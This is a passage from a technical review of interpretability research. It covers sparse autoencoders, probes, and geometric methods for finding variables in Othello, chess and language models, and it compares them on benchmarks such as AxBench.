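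Cao and colleagues reused the benchmark and noticed that even a perfect SAE could score only 128/192, or 0.667, on Othello coverage, because the calculation ignores the 64 properties for empty squares but still divides by all 192. If the published 0.52 has the same ceiling, the average over the 128 properties that count is 0.52 × 192/128 = 0.78. The probes' 0.99 is above that ceiling, so it can't be subject to it, and the gap between SAEs and probes may be smaller than it looks. For chess, an appendix to the benchmark paper lists SAE scores of 0.41 and 0.67, which are lower than those in the main results, with no explanation for the difference.

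The benchmark also shows how hard it would be to choose a good SAE without a known board to check it against. Researchers normally judge an SAE by how few features it uses and how well the network predicts when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the original activation. On these measures, dictionaries of 4,096 and 8,192 features looked equally good, but the larger ones scored better on the board. Cao and colleagues compared eight SAE designs with roughly the same number of active features per input and found reconstruction scores ranging from 0.46 to 0.94.

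### Why training merges variables

A reconstruction score well above coverage means the SAE has kept most of the information about the board but divided it into different units. Karvonen and colleagues attribute the gap to features for combinations of squares, such as "white pawn on e4 and white knight on f3". This feature is active only when both pieces are there, so it has perfect precision for each. But its recall is low, because the pawn is often on e4 when the knight isn't on f3. Several such features together can cover all the positions with a pawn on e4, even if none does alone.

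The sparsity penalty encourages these combinations. Suppose property A adds a vector a to the activation and property B adds a vector b, where the two vectors are perpendicular and have length 1. Out of 100 positions, A holds alone in 30, B holds alone in 30, and both hold in 40. An SAE with one feature for A and one for B rebuilds every activation perfectly. Each feature has strength 1 whenever its property holds, so the total penalty, in units of λ, is

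30 + 30 + (2 × 40) = 140

Now add a third feature for "A and B together", with direction (a + b)/√2. At strength √2, or about 1.41, it rebuilds a + b without help, so the other two features can be off in those 40 positions. The reconstruction is still perfect, but the penalty is lower:

30 + 30 + (1.41 × 40) ≈ 117

Training therefore favours the second dictionary, even though the network in this example represents A and B separately. A simple encoder can implement this dictionary. The feature that meant "A" in the first dictionary means "A without B" in the second, and the encoder can compute it by matching the pattern a − b. The result is 1 when only A holds and 0 when both do.

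The change lowers coverage. In the first dictionary, each property has a perfect feature, so coverage is 1. In the second, the best single feature for A is "A and B together", which has perfect precision but is active in only 40 of the 70 positions where A holds, so its F1 is 0.73. The same is true for B. Reconstruction is still perfect, because A holds exactly when either "A without B" or "A and B together" is active.

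A real dictionary has room for only some combinations, and including the most common ones improves sparsity the most. In Othello, moves flip whole lines of discs, so neighbouring squares often have the same owner. This may be why Aizi's SAE had a feature for five discs in a line.

Language models show a related effect, which *A Is for Absorption* (Chanin et al., 2024) calls feature absorption. It occurs when one property implies another. The word "short" starts with S, so an SAE can reduce its sparsity penalty by including the "starts with S" direction in its feature for "short" and leaving the general "starts with S" feature off for that word. Chanin and colleagues found gaps like this in features that otherwise looked like good first-letter detectors, and changing the size or sparsity of the SAE was not enough to remove them. These gaps are a particular problem when the variables are unknown,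 because someone who named a feature from its strongest examples would have no reason to suspect exceptions.

However, the penalty may not be the only reason for the combinations. Whether a move is legal depends on a whole line of squares, so the network itself may well compute features for lines. *I trained OthelloGPT-small, a 600k param model that predicts legal next moves*, an analysis of a small network for six-by-six Othello, argues that such networks build representations of patterns across several squares. Another researcher who trained SAEs on the original network found more single-square features in its middle layers and more combinations in its later ones, as we would expect if the later layers compute legal moves. Low coverage could therefore mean either that the SAE has merged variables the network represents separately or that the researchers' list splits up variables the network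 represents as one, and the scores don't distinguish between the two.

### Pins, threats and queens

Chess offers more interesting variables than the location of each piece. Karvonen and colleagues found an SAE feature that was active when a rook threatened another piece, wherever the two pieces stood. Another was active for moves that block a diagonal check with a piece that is then pinned, meaning it cannot move without exposing its king. A third seemed to represent a knight on e2 or e7. This makes more sense from a player's point of view, as an opponent's knight on the e-file, one square in front of the opponent's back rank.

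Nobody had labelled these features during training, though chess players would recognise most of them. Karvonen and colleagues also scored their SAEs on a list of strategic properties, chosen using their knowledge of chess and earlier research on the chess program AlphaZero. Some scores were very high, including an F1 of 1.00 for the best feature for whether the player to move was in check. Another property was whether an en passant capture, a special pawn move that is legal for only one turn, was available. The best feature for it scored 0.90, compared with 0.06 for an SAE on an untrained network.

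For "there is a pin on the board", the best feature scored only 0.33, compared with 0.25 on an untrained network. This need not contradict the pin feature found earlier by inspection, because that feature responds to one particular way of creating a pin and would miss most others. Linear probes for pins reached only 0.67, which suggests that the network may not represent "any pin" in a simple way.

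The comparison with the untrained network matters for high scores too. The best feature for "the player to move has a queen" scored 0.96, but the best feature on the untrained network scored 0.93. Properties like this one can be closely tied to how long the game has lasted or to the text of the moves, so a feature can predict them even if the network has learned little about chess.

Karvonen and colleagues also noticed that the features they could interpret usually represented the board relative to the player, as in "my king is pinned" rather than "the white king is pinned". An SAE might therefore have given researchers an earlier hint of the "mine" and "yours" variables that the first Othello probes failed to detect. The benchmark doesn't test this, because it uses only activations from just before White's move, when "mine" always means "white".

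### From a list of properties to a list of features

All of these scores compare an SAE with a list of variables that someone wrote beforehand. They can show that a method misses known variables, but not how many unexpected ones it finds, because a feature for something real but unlisted adds nothing to the score. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark is sensitive to researchers' preconceptions.

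Adding properties to the list helps only a little. In *How GPT Learns Layer by Layer*, Du, Hong and colleagues (2025) looked for features that track whether a disc is stable, meaning that no later move can flip it. Earlier Othello studies had not examined this property. They found features that predicted stability with AUROCs as high as 0.95, mostly in layers 2 to 4. But the features varied between random seeds, and Du and colleagues warn that they may represent simpler facts about edges and corners. The two highest scores in layer 2 give this worry some support, because they were for corner squares, where every disc is stable and predicting stability only requires detecting whether the square is occupied.

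Another approach is to start from the features and search for a description of each. Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, used decision trees to describe the network's own neurons. Each tree predicts a neuron's activation through a series of questions about the board, and the path to a high prediction can be read as a rule. In layer 5, compact trees explained more than 70% of the variance for 913 of 2,048 neurons. Switching off the neurons associated with particular patterns harmed the network's prediction of legal moves along those patterns about 5 to 10 times as much as along control patterns, so the rules captured something the network uses.

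Zhang applied decision trees to sparse features from SAEs and transcoders in a six-layer network that plays on a six-by-six board. A transcoder has the same structure as an SAE but produces the output of a layer's MLP from the MLP's input. Its features therefore describe a step of computation, while an SAE's features describe the information available after that step. The trees could use about 700 yes-or-no descriptors, including the contents of squares, recent moves, flipped discs and the number of legal moves.

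In the first layer, trees described 58.1% of the transcoder features and 35.8% of the SAE features almost perfectly, with an F1 above 0.99. Many of these features were very simple, such as "nobody has played on square 8". A more complex feature in the second layer was active when the board held at least 28 discs and the player had fewer than three legal moves, so in effect it detected the end of the game. By the last layer, the shares had fallen to 1.8% and 6.8%. Many other last-layer features had reasonably accurate trees, but Zhang considers most of them too deep and complicated for a person to understand.

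Zhang also tested whether the network uses the features. In a position where the latest move was on square 32, Zhang swapped the activations of two first-layer features, one for "the move is 32" and the other for "the move is 18". The probability of moves that were legal only after 32 fell from 12.7% to 0.2%, while the probability of the move that was legal only after 18 rose from 0.05% to 14.1%. In a second test, Zhang switched off nine fifth-layer features whose rules involved an opponent's disc on one square. The probability of a move that would be legal only without that disc rose from 0.02% to 7.4%. Switching off three of the nine raised it to 5.6%. The network thus seems to represent that disc across several features, as the gap between coverage and reconstruction would suggest.

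When a single tree could not describe a feature, Zhang tried a random forest, which combines the predictions of 100 trees and can capture more complicated rules. If the forest succeeded, the tree had been too simple. Neither method reached an F1 of 0.9 for 13% of the transcoder features and 20% of the SAE features, and Zhang concluded that the 700 descriptors lacked the concepts these features represent.

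These leftovers are the closest the Othello studies come to candidates for unanticipated variables. Zhang argues that they reflect the network's real representations, because the network's accuracy barely changes when the sparse features replace the original activations. But Zhang trained the SAEs and transcoders to preserve the network's predictions, not to rebuild its activations, and two dictionaries can perform equally well while dividing the same information differently. A leftover feature could be a concept that Othello players have never named, or a by-product of how this dictionary divided the information. We can't tell which from Zhang's six interventions, because they all used a single game and targeted features that the decision trees had already described.

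## Clustering and geometry as ways to find unnamed variables

If a network stores a variable along a curve, a sparse dictionary has to split it among several features, and someone reading those features one at a time may not realise they belong together. Geometric methods look for groups of features, or patterns in the activations, whose shape suggests a single variable. The best-known example is the circle on which language models place the days of the week.

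### Circles among dictionary features

*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud et al., 2024) first defines when a feature needs more than one dimension. A cloud of points in a plane does not need two dimensions if it is separable, meaning that some rotation of the axes makes the two coordinates statistically independent. Latitude and longitude, for example, might be two separate features that appear together. The cloud also does not need two if it is a mixture of features that are never active at the same time, such as dog breeds that each have their own direction. A circle does need two dimensions because it is neither separable nor a mixture. Under any rotation of the axes, knowing one coordinate of a point on the circle leaves at most two possible values for the other, so the coordinates are not independent. The circle also can't be a mixture of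 features with one direction each, since no straight line contains more than two of its points.

Real activations are noisy, so Engels and colleagues replaced the strict definition with two scores. The separability index is the minimum mutual information between the two coordinates across all rotations. The mixture index is the largest share of points that fits in a narrow band around a straight line. A good candidate has a high separability index and a low mixture index.

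Engels and colleagues found candidates by relying on a side effect of SAE training. Two directions are enough to reconstruct any point on a circle, but both would have to be active almost every time. The sparsity penalty discourages this, so the SAE tends to spread many directions around the circle and use only the few nearest each point. Because neighbouring directions have high cosine similarity, a clustering algorithm can group them. For each cluster, the researchers ran a large set of activations through the SAE, switched off every feature outside the cluster, and used PCA to plot the remaining reconstruction.

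On GPT-2 small, they sorted about 25,000 features into 1,000 clusters and inspected roughly 500 by hand. Three showed clear circles, for the days of the week, the months, and the years of the twentieth century, all in the right order. These clusters ranked 9th, 28th and 15th out of 1,000 on the two scores combined. On the larger Mistral 7B, they inspected about 2,000 clusters and found days and months again, but no other obviously interesting shapes that met their definition. The Mistral circles also contained some positions that nobody had asked for, including "weekend" between Saturday and Sunday, and "winter" between December and January.

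Engels and colleagues don't know why they found so few. They suggest that some high-scoring clusters may represent variables they couldn't interpret, that most such features may have more than two dimensions, that their clustering may be too weak, or that there may not be many to find.

### What the weekday circle does

Engels and colleagues tested whether models use the circles by giving the models prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly. GPT-2 has the same circles but answered only 8 weekday questions and 10 month questions correctly, so a network can have a circle without being able to do arithmetic with it.

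They then edited the activation at the word "Monday" by moving its position in the circle's plane to that of another day and replacing everything outside the plane with its average across prompts. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one for the other day. They had found this plane with a probe fitted to the known days, but the plane from clustering worked nearly as well. At layer 8 of Mistral, the model's average preference for the old answer over the new one was −2.01 after edits in the clustered plane and −2.58 after edits in the probe's plane. When they applied both planes to layer 6 without refitting, the clustered plane still gave −2.32, while the probe's gave 0.03.

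The edits show that the plane encodes which day the prompt named. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B solves calendar problems by ordinary addition rather than by rotating around the circle. Asked for the month six months after August, the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. When they copied the part of the activation that held the sum from the prompt "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer February. When they copied in the other direction, the model never named a month and gave the sum as a number in over 60% of cases, if answers of 114 are counted as 14.

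The addition takes place around layer 18, at the last position of the prompt. A calendar circle for the answer is not reliably detectable there until layers 22 to 25. The circles at layer 18 instead repeat every 2, 5 and 10 steps, which suits ordinary decimal numbers. Someone who found only the calendar circle would have identified a real variable but misunderstood how the model does the addition.

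It is also unclear whether the weekday circle is continuous. Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Monday" lies slightly toward Sunday and "very late on Monday" slightly toward Tuesday, which suggests that the model represents time continuously around the ring. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, reproduced these shifts in Llama-3.1-8B, but clock times moved the activation by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases about the weather, such as "very rainy", moved it about as far as clock times did. Pushing the activation halfway to the next day changed the model's estimate of a train's departure time by less than 0.02 hours, while an equal push in a direction outside the circle's plane changed it by one to two hours.

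Gupta and colleagues also checked whether the positions between days on the ring represent uncertainty about which day is meant. They used sentences like "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", which moved activations toward the centre of the ring instead of along the arc between the two days. They conclude that the model has seven separate states arranged in a circle, and that the arcs come from the curve researchers draw through those states. Weekdays are discrete, so a continuous variable such as colour might behave differently.

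### A shape predicted by theory

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) instead predicted a shape before looking for it. They trained small transformers on sequences from hidden Markov models, random processes that move between unseen states and emit tokens. To predict the next token as well as possible, an observer must track its belief, meaning the probability of each hidden state given the tokens so far.

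One of their processes, called Mess3, has three states and three tokens, A, B and C. Its published probabilities amount to a simple rule. At each step the process stays where it is with probability 0.9, or moves to each of the other states with probability 0.05. It then emits the token that matches its new state with probability 0.85, and each of the other two with probability 0.075. Here is how an observer who starts with no idea of the state should respond to an A followed by a B:

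| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief at the start | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Belief after seeing A | 0.850 | 0.075 | 0.075 |
| Allowing for a possible move | 0.773 | 0.114 | 0.114 |
| Chance of emitting B from that state | 0.075 | 0.850 | 0.075 |
| Product of the last two rows | 0.058 | 0.097 | 0.009 |
| Belief after seeing B (product ÷ total of 0.163) | 0.355 | 0.593 | 0.052 |

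The general formula combines these steps:

η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾1)

Here η is the old belief written as a row of probabilities, and η′ is the new one. Row i, column j of the matrix T⁽ˣ⁾ gives the probability that a process in state i moves to state j and emits token x. The symbol 1 is a column of ones, and multiplying by it adds up the entries, so the denominator is the probability of seeing x.

Three probabilities that add up to 1 can be plotted as a point in a triangle where each corner stands for certainty about one state. Each token maps the whole triangle to a smaller, distorted copy nearer one corner, the next token does the same to that copy, and so on. The beliefs for all possible sequences therefore form a fractal.

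Shai and colleagues computed the correct belief for every input and used linear regression to predict it from the transformer's 64-number activations. The predictions reproduced the fractal, even for inputs left out of the fit. When they shuffled the beliefs among inputs, the predictions all fell near the centre of the triangle, so the regression can't produce the fractal from just any activations.

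A second process included beliefs that give the same prediction for the next token but different predictions further ahead. The transformer represented many of these beliefs differently. Distances between its representations matched distances between the true beliefs well (R² = 0.95) and distances between next-token predictions poorly (R² = 0.31). This structure was visible only in the combined activations from all layers, so a search of one layer at a time would have missed it.

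This is only partly discovery, because the regression is a linear probe whose labels are beliefs. The researchers could calculate those labels because they had written the processes themselves, each with three to five hidden states. For a realistic board game, Shai and colleagues expect the space of beliefs to have more dimensions than the residual stream, so a network could store only a compressed version. The theory does not yet predict what that version would look like.

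*Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) comes closer to finding something unforeseen. PCA, which needs no labels, revealed two fractals in transformers trained on Mess3. The one in the final layer matched the predicted beliefs. The other appeared partway through the network, after the attention step, and had a markedly different shape that the belief theory had not predicted. The researchers explained this shape only afterward, by working out how attention combines earlier tokens. However, they already knew exactly which process had generated the data.

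### A curve for counting characters

Ordinary text has no known generating process from which researchers could calculate the variables a language model should represent. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2026) examines how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in fixed-width text. The model receives tokens rather than an image of the page, so it has to work out how many characters the current line contains, how wide the lines are, and whether the next word will fit.

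The researchers first tried patching and probing without dictionary features, partly to test whether those features were worth the effort, and made little progress. In hindsight, they had been probing for quantities that the model doesn't represent cleanly, such as a blend of current position and line width. They made progress after computing an attribution graph, a map of which internal features contributed to a particular output, for a line that was about to run out of room. One important feature was active when the previous line was 40 to 60 characters long, and another when the current line had 35 to 50 characters. Several counting features were often active at once with different strengths, so the researchers suspected that the features were pieces of one continuous curve.

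To find the rest of the curve, they measured the average activity of every feature at each character count and found ten that rose and fell smoothly over successive ranges. They then averaged the model's activations at each count from 1 to 150. These averages formed a twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95% of the variation among them. Replacing the average for the true count with the average for another count changed whether the model broke the line. Removing the six dimensions harmed the model's predictions mainly where the next token was a line break.

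A curve can keep 150 counts apart at similar distances from the origin, whereas a single direction would have to crowd them together or stretch to very large values. The model can also rotate a curve. Some attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, rotate the curve for the current count so that each count lines up with a slightly larger line width. The count and the width therefore match most strongly when only a few characters remain. Several heads do this with different offsets, and together they give a precise estimate of the remaining space.

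A linear probe for the character count had an R² of 0.985, so a researcher who guessed the variable and stopped there would have concluded that the model stores it along one direction. But once Gurnee and colleagues had the idea of a character count, most of their work depended on labels. Each average required sorting tokens by the true count. They say that this approach is straightforward for known continuous variables and difficult for concepts that are hard to express as a number.

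### Measuring the steps between activations

Another way to avoid guessing a variable is to look for unusual movement. Cao and colleagues built their detector of illegal Othello moves on the distance between successive activations. If zₜ is the activation after layer 5 at move t, the step length is

dₜ = ‖zₜ − zₜ₋₁‖

The typical step length changes over a game, so they compare each step with the mean μₜ and standard deviation σₜ at the same move number in legal games:

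gₜ = −(dₜ − μₜ)/σₜ

The minus sign gives unusually short steps a high score. The final score compares four steps from move t onward with the four before it:

Sₜ = √2 × [(gₜ + gₜ₊₁ + gₜ₊₂ + gₜ₊₃)/4 − (gₜ₋₁ + gₜ₋₂ + gₜ₋₃ + gₜ₋₄)/4]

They tested the score by replacing one move in a recorded game with an illegal one and comparing it with a legal move at the same point. The AUROC on raw activations was about 0.68 overall, 0.76 for moves that trapped no discs, and 0.60 for moves onto occupied squares. Measuring the steps between SAE codes instead raised the overall AUROC to about 0.75 with a Gated SAE, the best of eight designs.

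The scores for legal and illegal moves overlap too much for the detector to be practical. At the threshold Cao and colleagues chose for raw activations, it catches about 66% of illegal moves but also flags 37% of legal ones. If one move in 100 were illegal, only about 2% of the flagged moves would be illegal.

The detector needs no examples of illegal moves, but it does need games known to be legal to compute its averages. Labelled violations were also needed to find out which measure to use and that the Gated SAE was the best place to apply it. Cao and colleagues compared step length with two other measures, the length of the activation and the angle between successive steps. Step length did best in eight of the nine spaces they compared, and the angle's AUROC never exceeded 0.569. For activation length, illegal moves scored higher than legal ones in some spaces and lower in others.

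### Style axes and sign patterns

Two methods from 2026 need no training. In *Sampling Reveals Style*, Mallavarapu and Gu (2026) had a model answer the same prompt 30 times with some randomness, averaged the activations over each answer, and applied PCA. The top two components are the directions in which these averages vary most. To name each component, they steered the model both ways along it and asked another language model to describe how the resulting texts differed, which produced labels such as "formality" or "sarcasm".

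Eight people had separately listed the style controls they would want for each prompt. For Qwen3.5-4B, 72.8% of the discovered axes matched one of these requests. The figure was 38.4% when the same procedure used embeddings of the finished texts, where length and shared vocabulary dominated. On DeepSeek-7B-Chat it was only 35.3%, because the largest differences between the model's answers were in structure, not style. A match meant that the two labels had an embedding similarity of at least 0.65, and stricter thresholds steadily lowered the score. Any axis that nobody requested counts as a mistake, so finding an unanticipated style would lower the method's score.

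Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang (2026), in *The Signs Were Always There*, kept only the sign of each raw dimension of the residual stream. They ran every token in the vocabulary through the model on its own and found the tokens whose sign patterns were closest to that of a chosen seed. They then clustered those neighbours using the dimensions on which their signs disagreed. For the seed "France", this separated words for Paris from names of other countries. They kept a cluster if its members shared more signs than chance would explain, and merged clusters whose members overlapped by at least 90%.

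Across four models, this produced catalogues of between 37,327 and 682,323 concepts. Mistral 7B yielded 37,327 from its input embeddings and 81,006 from a later layer. The concepts separate their own members from random tokens almost perfectly, but this is a lenient test, since the members' shared signs define each concept. In running text, about 58% of dimensions keep the sign they had for the concept, and the patterns still detect the 175 concepts that Nalagatla and colleagues had listed by hand, with average scores of 0.82 to 0.96. Because the method looks at tokens in isolation, it mostly produces groups of related words and would miss a variable that depends on a whole situation, such as whether an Othello square is occupied.

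### What can pass for a variable

A cluster or curve may reflect how researchers collected and measured the activations. Word frequency can affect even the formal test that Engels and colleagues used. If the seven days of the week sit exactly at the corners of a heptagon and are equally common, a straight line can pass through at most 2/7 of the points. The mixture index is then 0.29, and the shape looks like a true two-dimensional feature. But if the text came from a newsletter in which 80% of the day names were Monday, a line through Monday and one other day would contain over 80% of the points, and the same network's heptagon would look like a mixture.

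Position is another common source of structure. In Othello-GPT, the activation has a length of about 300 at the first position and about 23 everywhere else, so a clustering method based on distance could easily find a cluster that only marks the start of the game. Cao and colleagues drop that position, and they balance their test games by move number because it was the strongest nuisance variable they found. Engels and colleagues mention earlier work showing that GPT-2's position vectors form a helix, which reflects only where a token comes in the text.

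The surrounding text can also hide a real cluster. Gupta and colleagues took 16-token excerpts from web pages, each ending in a weekday. Activations for the same day were scattered over 0.65 of the ring's radius, while neighbouring days were only 0.90 of the radius apart. The scatter fell to 0.23 when they replaced the weekday in each excerpt with each of the other six and subtracted the average activation. They could do this because they already knew that the variable was the day of the week.

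The results also depend on the choice of distance and ranking. On Mistral, if the similarity threshold for linking features was too low, all the features merged into one cluster, and if it was too high, every feature stood alone. The weekday cluster appeared only between these extremes, though over a fairly wide range. When Engels and colleagues tried a second way of combining their two scores on GPT-2, the weekday and year circles kept nearly the same ranks, but the months dropped from 28th to 105th. An analyst who inspected only the top 50 clusters would have missed the months with the second formula.

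Even when a method finds a real shape, someone still has to identify the variable it represents, and every method here relied on existing labels to do so. The weekday circle was easy to recognise because its points came from the words "Monday" to "Sunday". In Nalagatla and colleagues' catalogue, the seed tokens serve as labels. An unfamiliar variable might have no single word attached to it, and its cluster would then look much like the hundreds that Engels and colleagues examined and passed over.

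Researchers can steer along an unknown axis and read what changes, as Mallavarapu and Gu did, without having to recognise the shape. This works for style because the effect is visible in the text. In a model that forecasts epidemics or bank failures, the same experiment might only turn a 30% forecast into a 40% one, and researchers would still have to work out why.

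## Sparse autoencoders compared with probes, random dictionaries and neurons

On Othello and chess, researchers could score an SAE's features against the true board. Ordinary text has no equivalent ground truth, so researchers test SAEs on language models mainly by measuring whether the features help with a practical task, such as recognising a concept or steering a model toward it. SAEs have usually done worse than simpler methods on these tasks. Researchers disagree about what this means for discovery, where nobody can name the concept in advance.

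### Probing with and without a dictionary

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as deciding whether a headline ran on the front page or whether a named athlete plays basketball. They trained several kinds of ordinary probe on activations from Gemma-2-9B, an open language model from Google. For the SAE probes, they passed the same activations through an SAE's encoder, kept the 16 or 128 features whose average activity differed most between the "yes" and "no" examples, and fitted a linear probe to those features.

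Probes might learn more easily from SAE features than from raw activations. If one feature already represents "basketball", a few examples should be enough to find it, while a probe on raw activations has thousands of weights to fit. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore included conditions where this advantage should matter most, with as few as two training examples, as few as 5% of examples in one class, or up to half the labels corrupted.

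With so many tasks, an SAE probe will do best on some of them by luck. To allow for this, the study simulated a practitioner who tries every method, picks the one that does best on validation data, and then uses it on new test data. The study measured whether adding SAE probes to the practitioner's options improved test performance. With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner chose an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. Adding SAE probes didn't help when data was scarce or imbalanced either. Noisy labels make validation data unreliable, so for that case the study compared one SAE probe directly with a standard linear probe, and the SAE probe again had no advantage.

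An earlier Anthropic study found a slight advantage for SAE probes that use each feature's highest value anywhere in the text. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried this on 60 of their tasks, the SAE probes' win rate rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. It fell to 8.7% when the ordinary probes also used a good method of combining information from the whole text.

SAE probes were also less robust to changes in the data. One feature identified English sentences containing the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99, but its AUROC fell to 0.64 after the sentences were translated into French, because it did not respond to the French phrase. Anyone naming this feature from its strongest examples would probably have called it "living rooms" and expected it to work in any language.

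### Why a dictionary cannot add information

An SAE computes its code z from the activation x and nothing else. Any classifier that reads z is therefore also a classifier that reads x, with the encoder as its first step. In the notation of information theory, for any label y,

I(y; z) ≤ I(y; x)

where I(y; x) is the number of bits that x provides about y. The reconstruction x̂ comes from z, so it can't contain more than z does. If the SAE has no feature for a property, or sets a weak one to zero, some of the information about that property may be gone for good. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts*, suggest that this explains the poor probing results.

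The inequality compares the best possible classifiers, however complex, so it doesn't prove that a linear probe on z must do worse than a linear probe on x. In Othello, for example, a linear probe on activations could not read "black", which depends on the product of two other variables. An SAE with one feature for "mine on Black's turn" and another for "yours on White's turn" would let a linear probe read "black" by adding the two. A dictionary can make information easier to use even though it can't add any. On the 113 tasks, this benefit was seldom large enough to make up for the information the SAEs lost. The ordinary probes also included small neural networks, which can compute products without an SAE.

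### Detecting and steering 500 concepts

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, tested both detection and steering, using 500 concepts at each of two layers in two Gemma models. A language model wrote texts that did or did not express each concept. In the steering test, a language model rated each steered response 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, for following the user's instruction, and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a response that fails completely on any of them gets zero. These are averages over the four layers:

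| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting a language model | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference between average activations with and without the concept | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| SAE feature chosen by its published label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen using labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

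The SAEs did poorly even though the concepts came from the published labels of their own features. A language model had written those labels, and they seem to have been a large part of the problem. When Wu and colleagues ignored the labels and chose whichever feature best separated the training examples, detection rose from 0.695 to 0.917. The dictionary usually had a feature that tracked the concept, but its label was wrong. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that detected Italian concepts with an AUROC of 0.989, although its automatic description was "names of researchers and scientific authors".

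A sparse autoencoder can list candidate variables, but the difficulty is then working out what each one represents. Someone looking for an unknown variable has no labelled examples to help find the right feature, so they must rely on the features' descriptions. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that automatically generated descriptions tend to focus on individual words and miss more abstract concepts.

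Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) offer a partial rebuttal in *Steering LLMs?*, based on better labels. They matched SAE features to the tags that users put on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball", and kept the 50 best matches that passed their filters. On several of the site's forums, these features steered about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, but not as well as prompting. One filter selected features for their likely effect on the output, but dropping it made little difference. Features chosen only for when they were active usually also pushed the model toward the matching topic. However, the result covers only the best-matched features in a large dictionary, and people had supplied all the concepts.

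In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published its own negative results on practical tasks and announced that it would deprioritize SAE research. Peng and colleagues describe the decision as a response to the probing study and AxBench. Neel Nanda, who had found representations of "mine" and "yours" in Othello-GPT, co-wrote both the announcement and the probing study.

### Concepts as inputs and as outputs

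Peng and colleagues accept these results but think they test the wrong thing. In detection and steering, a person supplies the concept, whereas in discovery the method has to produce it. A probe for basketball players can't reveal the concept of basketball to someone who hasn't thought of it, but an SAE provides a list of candidates to read through. Peng and colleagues also argue that mistakes matter less in discovery, because researchers can collect new examples to check a variable they infer from a feature, while a detector's mistakes directly lower its score.

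A feature that detects a variable poorly can still help someone discover it. In the earlier example of merged variables, the feature for "A and B together" missed 30 of the 70 positions where A held. But someone who read 20 of its examples would see A in every one, and could then label new data for A and train an accurate probe.

Later checks cannot recover a variable that the dictionary leaves out. Tests on known concepts give some evidence of how many unknown variables are missing. SAE training has no access to which variables people have named, so a dictionary that lacks many known variables probably lacks many unknown ones too. It may even lack a larger share of the unknown ones, since people tend to have names for common things, and common things are easier for an SAE to learn.

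Neither benchmark measures this rate well. AxBench's concepts came from the SAEs' labels, so it could not include any that the labels missed. The 113 tasks had no such bias, but a probe on 128 features mainly shows whether the information is present somewhere among them, not whether any one feature would suggest the concept to a reader. For headlines published during the Obama administration, one of the best single features had an AUROC of 0.782, but it activated on strings of numbers, so its examples would not have led a reader to think of Obama. The board games come closer to the right test because their full lists of variables did not come from the SAEs, and average coverage there was only about half.

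Kantamneni and colleagues also made two small discoveries. One feature activated on ungrammatical sentences, including many that a standard dataset labelled as grammatical. When they asked three language models to judge 1,000 sentences from the dataset, the majority vote disagreed with 25% of the labels. In another dataset, a feature that responded to punctuation separated AI-written text from human text with an AUROC of 0.82, because the AI texts tended to end in a full stop and the human ones in a space.

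Nobody had been looking for either flaw, which supports Peng and colleagues. But once Kantamneni and colleagues knew about the flaws, they found that ordinary probes could have exposed them too. Most of the sentences that a grammar probe marked as ungrammatical were ungrammatical, regardless of their labels, and a probe for AI text responded most strongly to punctuation. Reading a probe's strongest examples can therefore also lead to discoveries, though the probe needs a labelled target first. Kantamneni and colleagues note that a probe finds only one broad direction, while an SAE might separate several independent clues.

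The positive evidence that Peng and colleagues cite is also weaker than the negative. It comes mainly from work on generating hypotheses from text data and work on tracing how a language model composes its answers. The same five authors wrote the hypothesis study. They also drew the distinction between acting on known concepts and discovering unknown ones after most of the results were known, so it still needs a test that it could fail. One such test would hide some known variables from several groups of analysts and give each group a different tool, such as SAE features, neurons or principal components. If the analysts with SAEs found no more of the variables than the others did, that would be evidence against the claim about discovery. *Position*, the same authors' version of the argument for a 2026 machine-learning conference, drops the advice against acting on known concepts from its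 title. Its abstract calls SAEs "especially powerful" for finding unknown concepts, where the earlier abstract called them "powerful".

### Dictionaries with random parts

Discovery also requires the listed features to be real. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, first tested this on artificial activations. They used 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space as the true features and made each activation by adding about 20 of them at varying strengths. They then trained four SAE designs, each with 3,200 features and about 20 active at a time, the ideal settings for this data. A true feature counted as recovered if its cosine similarity with some SAE feature was above 0.8.

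When some true features were much more common than others, as in real text, all four designs had a fraction of variance explained (FVE) of about 0.71. An FVE of 0 is equivalent to guessing the average activation, and 1 is perfect reconstruction. TopK recovered 43% of the true features, while the other three designs recovered only 7 to 9%. All four mainly found the most common features and missed nearly all the rare ones.

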